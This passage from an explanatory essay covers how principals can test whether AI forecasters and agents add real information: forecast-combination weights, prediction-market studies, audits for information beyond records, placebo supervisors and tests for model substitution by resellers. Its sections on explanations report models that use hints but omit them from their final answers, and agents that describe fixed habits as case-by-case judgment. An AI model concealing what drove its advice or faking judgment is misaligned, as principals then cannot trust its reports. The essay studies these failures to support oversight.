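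A principal who can already see the market price gains almost nothing from an advisor that repeats it. The principal needs incremental information, which is whatever the advisor's output adds to a prediction based on what the principal already knew or the default already used. Let *m* be the existing forecast, *a* the advisor's forecast, and *y* the outcome. The advisor has incremental information if the probability of *y* given both *m* and *a* differs from its probability given *m* alone. To test for this, the principal fits a model that predicts past outcomes from both forecasts and checks whether the advisor's forecast receives any weight.

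### How much weight should an advisor get?

John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weight in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, their errors have standard deviations *σ_m* and *σ_a*, and the errors have a correlation of *ρ*. If the advisor gets weight *w* and the existing forecast gets the rest, the combined forecast is (1 − *w*)*m* + *wa*, and the variance of its error is:

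variance = (1 − *w*)²*σ_m*² + *w*²*σ_a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ_mσ_a*

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

*w* = (*σ_m*² − *ρσ_mσ_a*) / (*σ_m*² + *σ_a*² − 2*ρσ_mσ_a*)

For example, suppose the market's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, the advisor's have 1.2, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The advisor's forecast then gets a weight of (1 − 0.6) / (1 + 1.44 − 1.2), or 0.32. Combining the two forecasts this way reduces the error variance from the market's 1.00 to 0.87, even though the advisor is less accurate than the market.

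The correlation matters as much as the advisor's own accuracy:

| Advisor | Standard deviation of error | Correlation with market's error | Weight | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor but independent | 2.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Somewhat worse than the market | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Nearly as good as the market | 1.05 | 0.952 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last advisor could be a program that adds a little random noise to the market price. Its errors are the market's errors plus the noise, so *ρ* equals *σ_m*/*σ_a* and the weight is zero. A principal who ranked the three advisors by accuracy would pick this one, the only one whose forecast adds nothing to the market price. If the correlation is higher than *σ_m*/*σ_a*, the best weight is negative, and the principal should adjust the market price away from the advisor's forecast. This can happen when an advisor overreacts to news that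 the market price already reflects.

The combined forecast equals *m* + *w*(*a* − *m*), so the weight *w* is the fraction of the way the principal should move from the market's forecast *m* toward the advisor's forecast *a*. If the weight is 0.32 and the advisor is 10 points above the market, the principal should raise the forecast by 3.2 points.

### Finding the weight from published scores

Researchers usually measure probability forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

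Let *B_a* and *B_m* be the Brier scores of the advisor and the market, and *S* the average squared difference between their forecasts. Expanding the squares gives *B_a* = *B_m* + *S* − 2*wS*, where *w* is the weight that gives the combination the best Brier score. Therefore:

*w* = ½ × [1 − (*B_a* − *B_m*) / *S*]

improvement over the market = *w*² × *S*

An advisor that is as accurate as the market should get half the weight, if the two ever disagree. A less accurate advisor should still get some weight if its score is worse by less than *S*. The improvement depends on both the weight and the amount of disagreement, much as the benefit of an agent depends on both *d* and *g*.

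An advisor that beats a weaker default may still know nothing its principal does not. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models only the questions from past prediction markets. On questions resolved after the study's cutoff date, the models' Brier scores were 0.024 to 0.033 better than that of a constant forecast of the base rate. The models could evidently tell likely events from unlikely ones, but the study did not compare their forecasts with market prices, so it is unclear whether someone who could see those prices would have learned anything from the forecasts.

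### The AIA Forecaster and the market

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) estimates this weight for a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten language-model agents search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervising agent then runs more searches to resolve their disagreements. Finally, a formula moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%.

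The researchers tested the system on 76 market questions from ForecastBench and on a harder set called MarketLiquid. MarketLiquid covers 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. They required the two weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, and they scored the combination on forecasts not used to fit the weights.

| | ForecastBench markets | MarketLiquid |
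|---|---|---|
| Brier score, AIA Forecaster | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Brier score, market | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Brier score, combination | 0.079 | 0.106 |
| Weight on AIA Forecaster (95% interval) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |

On MarketLiquid, the system was less accurate than the market but received a third of the weight in the combined forecast, and adding it improved the market's score by about 4%. By the formula above, these figures imply an *S* of about 0.045, so the system and the market typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points. The principal should have moved a third of that distance, about 7 points, toward the system.

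On the ForecastBench questions, the combination did slightly worse than the system alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price added nothing, but the system in the table had probably already seen the price. Its score of 0.075 matches another experiment on the same questions, where their searching system scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it. If so, the price was useful, and the combination counted it twice.

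A model that is shown the price can also do worse than the price alone. Without search, the model scored 0.116 on its own and 0.103 with the price, but the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). The principal would have done better to ignore that model and use the price.

One weakness of the MarketLiquid result is that the events were already over. A search engine may return an article written after the forecast date, and an advisor that reads it will seem to have information that the market lacked. This is why *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on tests with past events. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results contained such leaks. They found that removing the suspicious results changed the ForecastBench score by only 0.2%, but did not report how removing them would change the weight on MarketLiquid.

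A live test avoids the problem. In one from August 2025, the system scored 0.100 on 64 markets that closed within days and the market scored 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to establish a difference. The standard error of the weight is roughly √(*B*/(*nS*)), where *B* is the combination's Brier score and *n* is the number of independent questions. With the MarketLiquid figures, this is about 1.5/√*n*, so a principal would need about 170 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a weight of one third.

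### Combinations that did not help

Other studies have found no gain from combining models with the market. *ForecastGym* (2026) averaged the forecasts of four language models and blended the result with the market price. At the last point in time tested, the Brier scores were:

| Weight on the models | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.189 |
| 0.2 | 0.179 |
| 0 (market alone) | 0.176 |

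These scores make it unlikely that a positive weight below 0.2 would have helped. They imply an *S* of about 0.034, less than the 0.043 gap between the models and the market, so the best weight was slightly negative. Over all the points in time tested, it was about zero. The models therefore did not help someone who could see the price, but the AIA Forecaster apparently did. The studies used different systems and different questions, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the different results.

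A larger crowd of models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to forecast questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The models could not search the web, so Douven compared their forecasts with the market price at the time their training data ended. On 208 questions, the models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, about twice the market's 0.132. Douven did not combine the models with the market, but the formula would give positive weight to the models' average only if it typically differed from the market price by more than 37 points.

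Douven fitted weights to the models themselves, and the pattern matches Bates and Granger's theory. The size of a model's weight was related to how independent its errors were (a rank correlation of 0.48) and hardly at all to its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 models had negative weights. On 94 questions that were resolved after all the models' training, the weighted crowd scored 0.241, which is much better than the simple average's 0.313 but barely better than always answering 50%.

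Language models can add value when they start from the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied bets on whether particular words would come up. It gave a model the probability implied by the price and asked the model to revise it using news and company documents. A cautious mixture of the price and the revised forecast consistently beat the price alone. In this design, the advisor gets no credit for repeating the price, because the mixture differs from the price only when the model revises the probability.

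A market can also add nothing to a forecast that its user already has. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) combined market prices with FluSight, an ensemble of flu forecasts. The weight on the market that gave the best Brier score was exactly zero, even though the researchers chose it using the known outcomes, which could only favour the market. Someone who relied on the market for these questions would, however, have found the ensemble very informative.

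### When is disagreement informative?

An average weight can hide cases where the advisor deserves much more or much less. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. The models could search the web but did not see the market prices. Each model forecast at five points between a market's opening and its close. On the paper's skill scale, the market scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

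The models did best just after the markets opened, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill of 0.17 and three other models also beat the market. Just before the close, all ten models were far behind the market, and Claude's skill was −0.83. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few trades, so a model may find public information that traders have not yet used.

How sure the market was mattered too. Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points in 303 of 750 cases. These are the results for three of the four price groups:

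| Market price | Large disagreements | Share Claude won | Claude's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 68 | 80.9% | +0.48 |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 52 | 65.4% | +0.17 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 19.8% | −0.72 |

A principal should therefore take Claude's disagreement seriously when the market is undecided and mostly ignore it when the market is nearly certain. Hedging may explain part of the difference. When a model gives 75% and the market is at 97%, the lower figure may reflect only the model's general tendency to avoid extreme probabilities.

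Some of Claude's success with undecided markets could be matched by a simple rule that gives every market the same low probability. Across the whole benchmark, 73% of markets resolved to "no". If the undecided ones did so equally often, forecasting 27% for each would have given a skill of about 0.21, compared with 0.30 for all of Claude's forecasts in that group. The figures have no confidence intervals, and several of the 68 disagreements may concern the same market.

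Claude had a skill of −0.07 over all its forecasts, and when Lee and colleagues averaged the forecasts of pairs of models, no pair beat the market. They did not average a model with the market, but the published figures show that the best weighted average of Claude's forecasts and the market's would have given Claude some weight. Of Claude's 750 forecasts, 303 were more than 0.20 away from the price, so *S* was at least 303/750 × 0.20², or 0.016. Claude's Brier score was 6.8% worse than the market's, which is a gap of less than 0.016 unless the market's score was above 0.238, nearly as bad as always answering 50%. A principal would still have to confirm the weight on new markets.

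To use such a pattern, a principal must know it in advance. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) examines whether past results can identify the questions on which a model improves an existing forecast. If they can, a principal could vary the weight it gives the model from case to case, or pay for the model only where it is likely to help.

### AI, human and market forecasts in late 2026

AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best human ones. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on December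 1 that they scored −0.26 in the summer tournament, close enough to 0 that the difference could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The results from ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked above them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters mostly worked alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute itself acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for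 autumn 2026.

Few forecasters on ForecastBench beat the market. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, with an uncorrected 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040. Because the institute had already singled out Cassi's system, this interval is reasonable evidence that the system beat the market.

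The comparison was somewhat unfair to the other entries because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the models' instructions was ten days older. But the institute's own test models also scored lower than the older price would have. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

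An entry can be less accurate than the price and still add information to it, as the AIA result shows. Testing for this would require combining each entry with the price and checking the entry's weight on later questions. The same applies to the tournaments between bots and professionals. In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Combining the forecasts of two teams that are about equally accurate but do well on different questions should improve accuracy.

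An AI can also find the market price without anyone providing it. Good Judgment reports that the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on past interest-rate decisions by the U.S. Federal Reserve and found it about as accurate as the market. According to its explanation for its April 2026 forecast, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Blocking the sites that publish prices, as Alur and colleagues did in some experiments, makes it easier to tell an independent forecast from a copy, though news articles may still quote the price.

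### When a model repeats a doctor's suspicion

Hospital software can reproduce a doctor's belief even if nobody has recorded that belief. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and the orders go into the patient's record. A model that uses the record can then accurately predict sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Brett Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues measured how well models can predict patient outcomes from such clues. They used administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions and gave their models patients' demographic details, information from admission, and first-day charges. Charges show which tests and treatments the doctors chose but not what the tests found. The area under the curve (AUC) for predicting death in hospital was 0.89, which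 means there was an 89% chance that a model would assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

The result was close to those of published models that used full medical records. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected something the doctors missed. The similarity doesn't prove that the other models relied only on doctors' suspicions, because two models can reach the same accuracy with different information.

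In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues studied a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic in about 77,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to test for or treat sepsis.

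The second figure covers a harder task, since doctors notice the obvious cases first. That task is also the one that matters for an alert, because an alert can speed up treatment only if treatment has not begun. The same model might still be worth paying for if it helps a manager plan next week's beds, since the manager doesn't know what each doctor suspects and the orders reflect those suspicions.

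### Testing for information outside the record

The weight test works when the existing knowledge is a single forecast. Often it is a whole set of facts about each case, and a regression could miss some way in which those facts predict the outcome. The advisor would then get credit for information that was already in the record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), by Rohan Alur and other researchers, offers a test that avoids this problem. It was designed to find out whether human experts use information that is absent from the recorded facts:

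1. Find pairs of cases with the same recorded facts.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Calculate the total error of the predictions after the swaps, and repeat the process many times.
4. Count how often the swapped predictions do at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert knows nothing relevant beyond the recorded facts, swapping the predictions within a pair of cases should leave them about as accurate as before. If the real predictions are almost always more accurate than the swapped ones, the expert must be using other information, such as a patient's appearance or a remark in conversation.

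The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. These decisions contained information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate. A hospital that kept only the more accurate of the two would have lost that information.

A principal could use the same test on an AI advisor by pairing cases to which the principal gave the same estimate. Suppose an investor gave two companies the same 30% chance of missing a loan payment, while the advisor gave one 20% and the other 45%, and exactly one of them missed the payment. If the advisor adds no information, it had a 50% chance of giving the higher figure to the company that missed the payment. If it did so in 9 of 10 such pairs, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

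An AI that receives only the recorded facts cannot pass a test that matches cases on all of those facts, because its predictions for two matched cases can differ only at random. It may still be valuable if it interprets the facts better than the principal does. Matching cases on the principal's estimate instead gives the advisor credit for better reasoning as well as for new information. The principal must write down the estimate before seeing the advice and keep it out of the advisor's instructions, since an advisor may have an incentive to tell the principal what they already believe.

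Exact matches are rare when the record contains many facts. With near matches, the advisor may pass by using small recorded differences between the cases, so the principal should check that the result holds for closer matches. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, and an advisor can pass with information too slight to change any decision. Before paying for the advisor, the principal still needs to estimate the gain from departing from the default policy and compare it with the cost.

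## How can an agent that only appears to exercise judgment be detected?

Comparing outcomes can take hundreds or thousands of cases. A principal can often find out sooner, and more cheaply, whether an agent is exercising any judgment at all. An agent can give a false appearance of judgment in three ways, and each has its own test:

- A fixed strategy. The agent follows the same habit in every case but describes each decision as a response to that case. The test is to change the facts and see whether the decision changes.
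- Empty interventions. The agent steps in at sensible moments, but what it recommends does no more good than a random choice would. The test is to replace its choices with random ones.
- A cheaper model. The seller charges for a strong model and supplies a weaker one. The test is to compare the outputs with those of the model the principal is paying for.

### Changing the facts

Suppose a shop pays an agent to settle complaints about damaged goods, and the agent explains each decision. The shop takes 100 complaints for which the agent gave a refund and makes two altered copies of each. In one copy, it changes a fact that should reverse the decision, for example by moving the purchase date outside the guarantee period. In the other, it changes a fact that should make no difference, such as the customer's name. These are possible results for three agents:

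| | Decisions changed by the date | Decisions changed by the name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 6 | 74 |
| Agent B | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Agent C | 42 | 40 | 2 |

Agent A responds to the date. Agent B gives refunds almost regardless of the facts, so the shop could replace it with a rule to refund everyone. Agent C changed 42 decisions when the date changed, which would have looked like judgment if the shop had changed only the dates, but it reacts almost as often to a new name. With 100 complaints, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between agent C's two rates is roughly −12 to 16 points, so a weak response to the date is still possible.

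The shop can find out why agent C changes its decisions so often by running the unaltered complaints again. If about 40 decisions still change, the agent is noisy. If only a few do, the agent is reacting to customers' names, which is a more serious fault.

Agent A's result doesn't show that the agent is worth paying for, because a rule that checks the date would do at least as well. The shop should therefore run its default policy on the same altered complaints, and alter some facts that the default ignores. It should also test several kinds of fact, since an agent might consider dates but not photos. The shop should decide the right answer to each altered complaint before running the test.

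The test needs no outcomes, so it can be finished before the agent makes a single real decision. (Wang's swapped headlines applied the same idea to trading agents, but measured the results of their trades as well as their choices.)

### Habits that ignore costs

The cost of gathering information should also affect an agent's decisions. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether it does. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,000 factual questions that it could answer either from memory or after looking something up. A correct answer from memory was worth 1 point. Looking something up multiplied the value of a correct answer by a factor *γ*, which varied between 0.1 and 0.65 and which the agent knew. Looking up is worthwhile if:

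*γ* × chance of being right after looking up > chance of being right from memory

The model was right 22.6% of the time when it never looked anything up and 57.8% of the time when it always looked things up. For a question with these average chances of a correct answer, looking it up is the better choice only if *γ* is above 0.39.

With its written reasoning switched off, the agent looked things up for 97.7% of questions, regardless of how much a lookup cost. With reasoning on, the figure fell to 61.4%, but cost still had little influence. The agent mostly answered directly if it could think of a plausible answer and otherwise looked one up.

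Ding and colleagues then told the agent how likely it was to be right from memory. They estimated this by asking the model how confident it was and adjusting the answer based on how often it had been right at that level of confidence before. The agent now looked things up for 65.3% of questions, but it did so much more often when the penalty for looking up was small than when it was large. Its average score rose slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293. The overall lookup rate had barely changed, so a principal who saw only that rate would not have noticed that the agent had started to respond to the penalty.

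In another task, the agent had to write a program to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could run small tests first to find out the format, or run its program straight away. Without estimates of the likely format, the agent always tested first, even when the penalty for a failed run was small. Training that rewarded success minus penalties did not change this. When the agent also received the probability of each format, it sometimes ran the program first, and did so less often as the penalty for failed runs increased. After training, the agent scored 0.259 without the probabilities and 0.268 with them.

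The model could do the necessary reasoning if it had the right numbers. In a simple game of finding a prize in one of three boxes, it followed the best strategy in 94% of rounds when it was given the odds and could reason in writing, but in only 20% when it was given the odds and could not. Giving an agent explicit probabilities may therefore be an easy way to correct its fixed habit. These results come from one small model, and stronger models may respond to costs without this help.

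### When a fixed response is right

An agent that doesn't respond to a change may be right. The stock-ordering agent, for example, would have been right to repeat the formula if demand had been steady. In the file task, always testing first worked well when failed runs carried a large penalty, and always running the program first worked well when the penalty was small.

A low response rate is evidence against an agent only if the test includes cases where the default is wrong. A random sample may contain very few of these. If the default is right 95% of the time, 100 cases will include only about five failures, too few to distinguish a good agent from a copy of the default.

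The principal can instead collect 50 cases where the default fails and 50 where it succeeds. Suppose the agent corrects 40 of the 50 failures and wrongly overrides 3 of the 50 successes. This agent clearly has some judgment, because a copy of the default would have changed none of the 100 decisions, and an agent that overrode at random would have overridden the default about equally often in both groups.

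An agent that shows judgment on the balanced test may still not be worth using. If the default fails in 50 of 1,000 ordinary cases, then at the same rates as in the test, the agent would correct 40 of those failures (80%) but wrongly override 57 of the 950 successes (6%). It would add value only if a correction gained considerably more than a wrong override lost. To estimate the gain, the principal has to weight the test results by how often each kind of case occurs.

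The principal should also choose failures that the agent could have foreseen from the information available at the time. If a stock formula orders too little because of a jump in demand that no one could have predicted, an agent that left the order alone was right to do so.

### Are stated reasons evidence of judgment?

An agent's explanation can be true and still have nothing to do with its decision. Suppose an agent refuses a refund because the guarantee has expired, but writes that the photo shows no damage. The photo does show no damage, so a reader who checks the explanation will find nothing wrong. To find out whether the photo mattered, the shop can replace it with one that shows obvious damage. If the agent still refuses, the photo did not decide the case. The lack of damage may still have been enough on its own for the agent to refuse, so the shop should also swap the photos in a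 version of the case where the guarantee is still valid.

Researchers test explanations in a similar way, by adding a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added sentence, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by one of the other options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

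Some switches to the hinted option happen by chance. If a model changes its answer in 9% of reruns and there are three other options, it will land on the hinted one in about 3% of cases even without the hint. If it switches to the hinted option in 30% of cases, about a tenth of those switches are probably noise, with no influence from the hint for the model to disclose.

*Lie to Me* (2026) follows up a 2025 study by Anthropic, which found that models often fail to mention such hints even in the reasoning they write before answering. In the newer study, three models usually mentioned the hint in that reasoning but almost never in the answer itself:

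| | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A principal who sees only the final advice would therefore learn almost nothing about the hint's influence. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, which can count a passing mention as a disclosure. The choice of method makes a large difference. Across all the models in the study, one automated method classified 69.7% of explanations as faithful and another classified 82.6% as faithful.

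The study also found that models were less open about hints that put social pressure on them than about hints that involved breaking rules. An agent whose instructions include its principal's opinion might therefore repeat that opinion without admitting where it came from. However, the two methods' results differed most for hints that invite the model to agree with someone (by 43 percentage points), so the size of this effect is uncertain.

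Missing reasons are also weak evidence that an agent lacks judgment, because a model can use a fact without writing it down. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint it used. Explanations always leave out some of what went into a decision, and an omission doesn't make them false. For example, a good agent might notice several signs that a complaint resembles earlier fraud but mention only the strongest.

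An agent's stated reasons are still useful for choosing which facts to change. If it says that it refused a refund because of the photo, the shop can alter the photo first and see whether the decision changes. The result is much better evidence than the explanation.

### The placebo advisor

Some advisors step in while a person or another agent is working. If results improve, the cause may be the content of the advice or simply the interruption, which might make the person or agent check their work. A placebo advisor can help separate the two, much as a placebo does in a medical trial. It steps in at the same moments as the real advisor but makes its choices at random. If the real advisor does no better than the placebo, the content of its advice adds nothing.

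*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) used a placebo to test whether a cheap model could save money by supervising an expensive one. The expensive model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked through computer tasks by typing commands. The supervisor, Jev 1.13, was a small model that chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each. Each decision cost about $0.00008.

The supervisor gave its opinion in four situations: after repeated failures, when the agent seemed to be going in circles, after every ten steps, and when the agent said it had finished. In the first three, it could tell the agent to continue, gather more information or try another approach, or it could abandon the task. When the agent said it had finished, the supervisor could accept this or ask it to check its work. Apart from abandoning a task, the supervisor could influence the agent only by sending one of three fixed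 messages.

Vats compared five arrangements on 21 tasks not used to set up the study. Each arrangement attempted each task three times, for 315 trials in total. The placebo chose at random, with the same frequencies as Jev in earlier trials on other tasks. For example, it accepted 65% of requests to finish and asked for a check in the other 35%.

| Supervisor | Tasks passed | Cost per attempt | Cost relative to no supervisor | Requests to check work, per attempt |
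|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | 1 | – |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.47 | 1.30 |
| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Placebo | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

(The relative costs are averages of the ratios for individual tasks, so they differ from the ratios of the average costs.)

Jev raised costs by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 36%), and the pass rate stayed the same. Jev's own fees were only 0.11% of spending, and the rest of the increase came from Sonnet's extra work. Jev also cost 22% more than the placebo (8% to 39%), without a detectable difference in the pass rate.

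### Why a good ranking led to bad advice

Jev could, to some extent, distinguish passing attempts from failing ones. For 53 moments when the unsupervised agent had reported that it was finished, Vats asked each supervisor for its assessment but did not act on it. Jev gave a passing attempt a higher probability of being finished than a failing one 78% of the time, compared with 62% for the fixed rules and 60% for Haiku. Guessing would give 50%.

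But Jev's probabilities were much too low. On average it gave attempts a 50% chance of being complete, when 87% of them passed. Acting on these probabilities, it would have accepted 24 attempts, of which 23 passed, and asked for a check on the other 29, where a check could have helped with at most the 6 that failed. Like the STOCKTAKE ordering agents that recognised a problem and then responded badly, Jev had useful information but no good rule for acting on it.

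A check is worthwhile only if the chance of a problem is above a threshold, which is lower when checks take few resources and usually repair a failing attempt. Jev asked for a check whenever it put the probability of "not finished" above 50%, but its probabilities were wrong. Correcting them would lead to fewer checks. Even then, about four in five of the attempts that Jev doubted most were already correct.

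Abandoning hopeless tasks was the only option designed to save money, and no supervisor ever chose it. It offered the largest savings, since 10 of the 17 failures without a supervisor ended only when the agent ran out of time or money. Jev's other messages seem to have made the agent work longer. Attempts took an average of 16.0 steps with Jev and 13.3 without a supervisor, and most of the extra cost did not come after requests to check work.

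The study provides much better evidence about cost than about success. With only 21 tasks, 14 of them easy, the interval for Jev's effect on the pass rate runs from −11.1 to +12.7 percentage points. Jev added about $0.029 to the cost of each attempt. If a completed task is worth $5 to the principal, a 0.6-point rise in the pass rate would cover that cost, but the study was too small to detect it. Vats shows that Jev failed to save money, but doesn't rule out that Jev is valuable when success is worth far more than computing.

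The placebo comparison is also flawed, because the placebo requested a third fewer checks than Jev did. Its request frequencies came from a small set of earlier decisions (23 about finishing and 8 about progress). Vats concludes that Jev's choices caused the extra cost, rather than the act of intervening, but some of the difference may come from how often Jev requested checks rather than when. A stricter placebo would make exactly as many requests as the real advisor, at random moments.

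### Is the seller supplying the right model?

A principal may also be paying for judgment that the seller doesn't supply. Many buyers use language models through resellers and see only the text that comes back. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually identify their model family but gave unreliable answers about size or version.

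Two-sample testing is a better method. The buyer sends the same questions many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, such as the developer's own service, and checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Suppose the buyer asks each for a random number between 1 and 10, 100 times. If the trusted copy answers "7" 60 times and the service 30 times, the 30-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

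Longer texts almost never repeat exactly, so the buyer has to measure how similar they are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same question have the same token. They then calculate:

distance = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

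If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets are on average about as similar as two from the same set, so the distance is close to zero. If answers average 12 matching tokens within each set and 9 between the sets, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To judge whether that is more than chance, the buyer can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

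Gao and colleagues used 250 answers from each source, ten for each of 25 questions. In the median case, the test detected 77.4% of changes such as compressing the model to save memory. It detected every swap between models of different families, and about three quarters of swaps within the Llama family. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the models that Meta had released, and each test cost less than $1. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose services all passed.)

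### Newer tests and their error rates

Several tests from 2026 need fewer or simpler answers, or can detect a substitution that affects only some requests. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five questions that call for random choices, as in the example of the numbers, and compare the answers with a stored set from a trusted source. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test meant to distinguish a different model from the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It corrects for differences that affect all the answers, such as a setting that makes the text more varied, and then counts the answers that still look out of place.

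| | Answers per test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Detected 77.4% of modified models (median) |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for each of four claimed models |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | 80 | Flagged 78% of substitutions |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | With 10% of answers substituted, detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings |

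Substituting only some of the answers is much harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed model and 80% from the original, the kind of test that Gao and colleagues use flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an honest service. API-TAIL did far better, but its three weakest results all involved the previous version of the same model, and in one of them it detected nothing. It also requires the buyer to run a copy of the claimed model, so buyers cannot use it to check closed models such as Claude or GPT.

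A significant difference doesn't prove that the seller is cheating. When Miao and colleagues gave DeepSeek Flash a harmless extra instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, their test flagged it at least 99% of the time, although the model was the right one. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* flagged only 8% of small changes to the temperature setting, which controls how varied the text is. But suppose only 10% of services substitute a model and the rest have slightly different settings. The test would then flag 7.8% of all services correctly and 7.2% wrongly, so only about half of those flagged would be cheating. A buyer should ask the seller about settings and repeat the test before making an accusation.

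The evidence of substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models without the developers' permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services from three such resellers, and eleven failed a test that identifies models from their answers to chosen questions. In trials where the researchers knew the true model, the test wrongly failed 3% of services that supplied the advertised model. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 services would fail by chance.

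Ordinary quality tests can miss the substitution of one model for another. One service sold as GPT-4o-mini gave answers that resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score 44.6% and 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics. A buyer who tested only science would hardly have noticed a difference.

All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers could not establish the cause. A buyer therefore needs to test the quality of the answers as well as the model's identity.

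The most reliable proof would come from processors that can certify which program and which model they are running. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total output when such a system handled 64 requests at once. But a buyer can use this proof only if the seller offers it.

### Paying for more reasoning

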